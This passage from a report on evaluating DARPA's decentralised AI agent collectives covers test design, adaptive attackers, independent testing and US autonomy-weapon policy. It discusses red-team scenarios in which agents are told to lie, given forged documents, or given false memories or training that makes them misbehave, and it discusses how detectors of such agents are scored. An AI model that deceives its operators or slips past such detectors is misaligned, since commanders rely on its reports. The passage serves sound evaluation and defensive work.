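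On the other hand, an instructed agent can know the mission from the start and lie at the worst moment. A real intruder may know less about the mission and may leave traces that the simulation does not include, such as a new signing key or strange network activity. A result from instructed agents could therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

The testers can compromise agents in several ways to see which kinds a detector catches. Some agents could follow instructions to lie, some could read forged documents, and others could have false memories or earlier training that makes them misbehave. A rival team could design further attacks. If the detector catches 95 per cent of the instructed agents but only 40 per cent of the others, the testers should report both figures, because an average would depend on the mix of agents they chose.

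### From simulation to the field

Developers can unintentionally tune a collective to a particular simulation, and DICE teams will work with several releases of the same platform over almost three years. DARPA's plan helps guard against this by having the test team set the final missions in month 34 and keep them from the competitors until the contest in month 35. The testers should also keep some deception methods secret until the end.

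An opponent that can keep trying is much more dangerous than one that attacks once. If a collective stops 90 per cent of forged reports and an enemy tries 20 different forgeries, the enemy has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one through, assuming the results are independent. A realistic test should let the attackers see which attempts failed, improve them and try again. It should also give them access to any of the collective's models that a real enemy could obtain.

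After the simulation, the collective could analyse reports from past exercises in which umpires recorded what really happened. It could then advise during a live exercise without anyone acting on its recommendations, so its mistakes would do no harm. A unit would use it only after that, against people who try to jam the unit's radios, forge reports and place decoys. A human staff and an orchestrated system should also be tested at each stage, because either may cope better with real reports than it did with simulated ones.

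The people who judge these tests should have no stake in the result, but the Pentagon's current arrangements may make that difficult. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a joint task force on autonomous warfare is responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. Because its job includes deploying systems, it has a reason to want them to pass. A Senate proposal would also give operational test authority to a new command for robotic and autonomous systems.

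The officials in charge of Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's effort to field autonomous systems faster, say they will use results from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes their letter, which promises that systems "will not be declared ready on paper" but does not say when operational testing will begin. Exercises can provide good evidence because umpires know the true situation. Combat is realistic, but it often leaves unclear whether a decision was right, and one safe crossing is only one trial.

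### What American rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in November 2012 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* reports that a 2023 update left the directive's core unchanged, and that the department requires extensive testing, reviews and management oversight before it approves a weapon system. The directive also calls for such weapons to work as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt.

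These rules may not cover a collective that only gives advice. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets" after activation without further human intervention. A collective that recommends which bridge a convoy should cross does not do this, although a mistake could destroy the convoy. Passing the directive's tests also would not show a collective advantage, because a weapon can be safe enough to approve without being better than a simpler one.

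The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Mondaq dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline for the updated directive in early September, so its 2023 requirements may no longer apply in full. The memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use.

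Military AI may also move from giving advice to taking action. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that envisages systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official said in response that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. A collective that had proved good at recommending routes would still need new tests before it started attacks.

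### The least evidence for each claim

The table lists the minimum evidence needed to support several claims that developers or military officials might make about a collective. The mission counts come from the examples above and would change with the size of the expected difference.

| Claim | Least evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The software can run 100,000 agents | A few complete runs at that size, within the planned time and budget |
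| The agents use one another's private facts | Pairs of missions in which changing one private fact changes the right decision, and better results than an independent vote |
| The group's stated confidence is reliable | Several hundred new missions with known answers, including shared errors and deception |
| Confident wrong consensus is rare (below 1 per cent) | About 300 varied missions without a single case |
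| Larger groups make better decisions | Tests at several sizes with the same facts and total budgets, and many different missions at each size |
| The group can isolate compromised agents | Missions with and without compromised agents, forms of compromise that the developers have not seen, and a count of honest agents and facts lost |
| Decentralisation beats central control | About 155 missions that both systems attempt with equal budgets, if the expected gap is 10 percentage points, and a strong orchestrated system with backups |
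| Decentralisation beats central control under attack | The same comparison while both systems face compromised agents, forged reports and lost links |
| The collective has an advantage in the field | Repeated exercises that independent testers judge, with adaptive human opponents and the best single-agent, orchestrated and human alternatives |
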